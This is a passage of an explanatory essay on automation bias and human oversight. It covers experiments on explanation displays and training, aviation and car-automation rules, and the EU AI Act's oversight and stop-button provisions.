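The fuller display did not help people with the more reliable aid reject bad advice. They rejected the wrong plan 65 percent of the time with the fuller display and 67 percent with the simpler one. Among people who had the fuller display, those with the more reliable aid rejected fewer bad plans than those with the less reliable one (65 percent against 76). The missing hazard was visible, but people who had learned that the aid was usually right probably looked less closely. Similarly, the graphics that showed drivers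 what an automated car had detected did not clearly increase takeovers. The result of Gegoff's experiment suggests that explanations most help people who already intend to check. The participants were novices and all received some explanation, so the result does not show that explanations are useless against errors.

An explanation of advice cannot help once the advice has stopped, so the operator also needs a display of the automation's state. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a cockpit interface should convey. Of the items listed, the automation's current state would reveal an automation failure, while the validity of its data and whether its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances would help expose an automation error. Another item, a sign that the automation is approaching a limit, would have warned the crew of China Airlines 006 before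 there was an error or a failure.

### Training with real breakdowns

The Berlin experiments suggest that experiencing a breakdown does more than being warned about one, but it is not the only training worth giving. Reichenbach and colleagues asked the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis what they had seen. Six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what the readings showed. Telling students like these four to check more would achieve little, since they had already opened the readings. A trainer would do better to ask them to state what each reading meant before they confirmed the diagnosis.

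This sort of training addresses only errors of a kind that people have already met; experience of misses did not protect students from wrong diagnoses. Training for automation failures has to include practice doing the work without the automation. NATS had data-entry terminals at its second control centre, in Prestwick, but had not trained the staff there to enter full flight plans. The panel that reviewed the shutdown recommended regular rehearsals of major outages with airlines and airports. Such rehearsals would make a handover easier, but they would not help anyone notice a flight plan that the software had processed wrongly.

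### What the rules require

Rules for autopilots deal most directly with failures. In the United States, the certification standard for large airliners (section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations) requires a visual and audible warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengages, distinct from every other cockpit warning. This makes a stop less likely to go unnoticed. The warning requirement would not have covered the release of altitude hold on Eastern 401, because the autopilot stayed engaged. But the standard also requires the cockpit to show the current mode and any change of mode, and the position of a switch is not enough to meet this requirement. That addresses the partial loss that Eastern's crew overlooked. Neither requirement would reveal an autopilot that is in the right mode but flying to the wrong place.

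UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it has to issue a request and keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to begin slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, though it may begin at once after a severe fault. The regulation turns many possible failures into handovers and provides a fallback for a driver who misses the request. This works only if the car detects that a takeover is needed. A car that has not detected a pedestrian won't issue a request in response, so the takeover rules don't address that error, and the car's sensors have to be good enough to prevent it.

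The European Union's AI Act covers both automation errors and automation failures. Article 14 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse their output. The people overseeing these systems must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. These provisions mainly address errors and depend on the operator, although instructions alone have not prevented automation bias in experiments. Article 15 addresses failures more directly, mentioning backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

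Article 14 also requires a means of interrupting the system, such as a stop button, that halts it in a safe state. This lets a person make the choice that the flight-planning software made automatically, but the button helps only if that person has already noticed the error.

The Act goes further for software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This works like comparing the readings of separate sensors. It can catch a false match if each person checks the match independently, but if they have all learned that the software is nearly always right, they may all agree with it for that reason.
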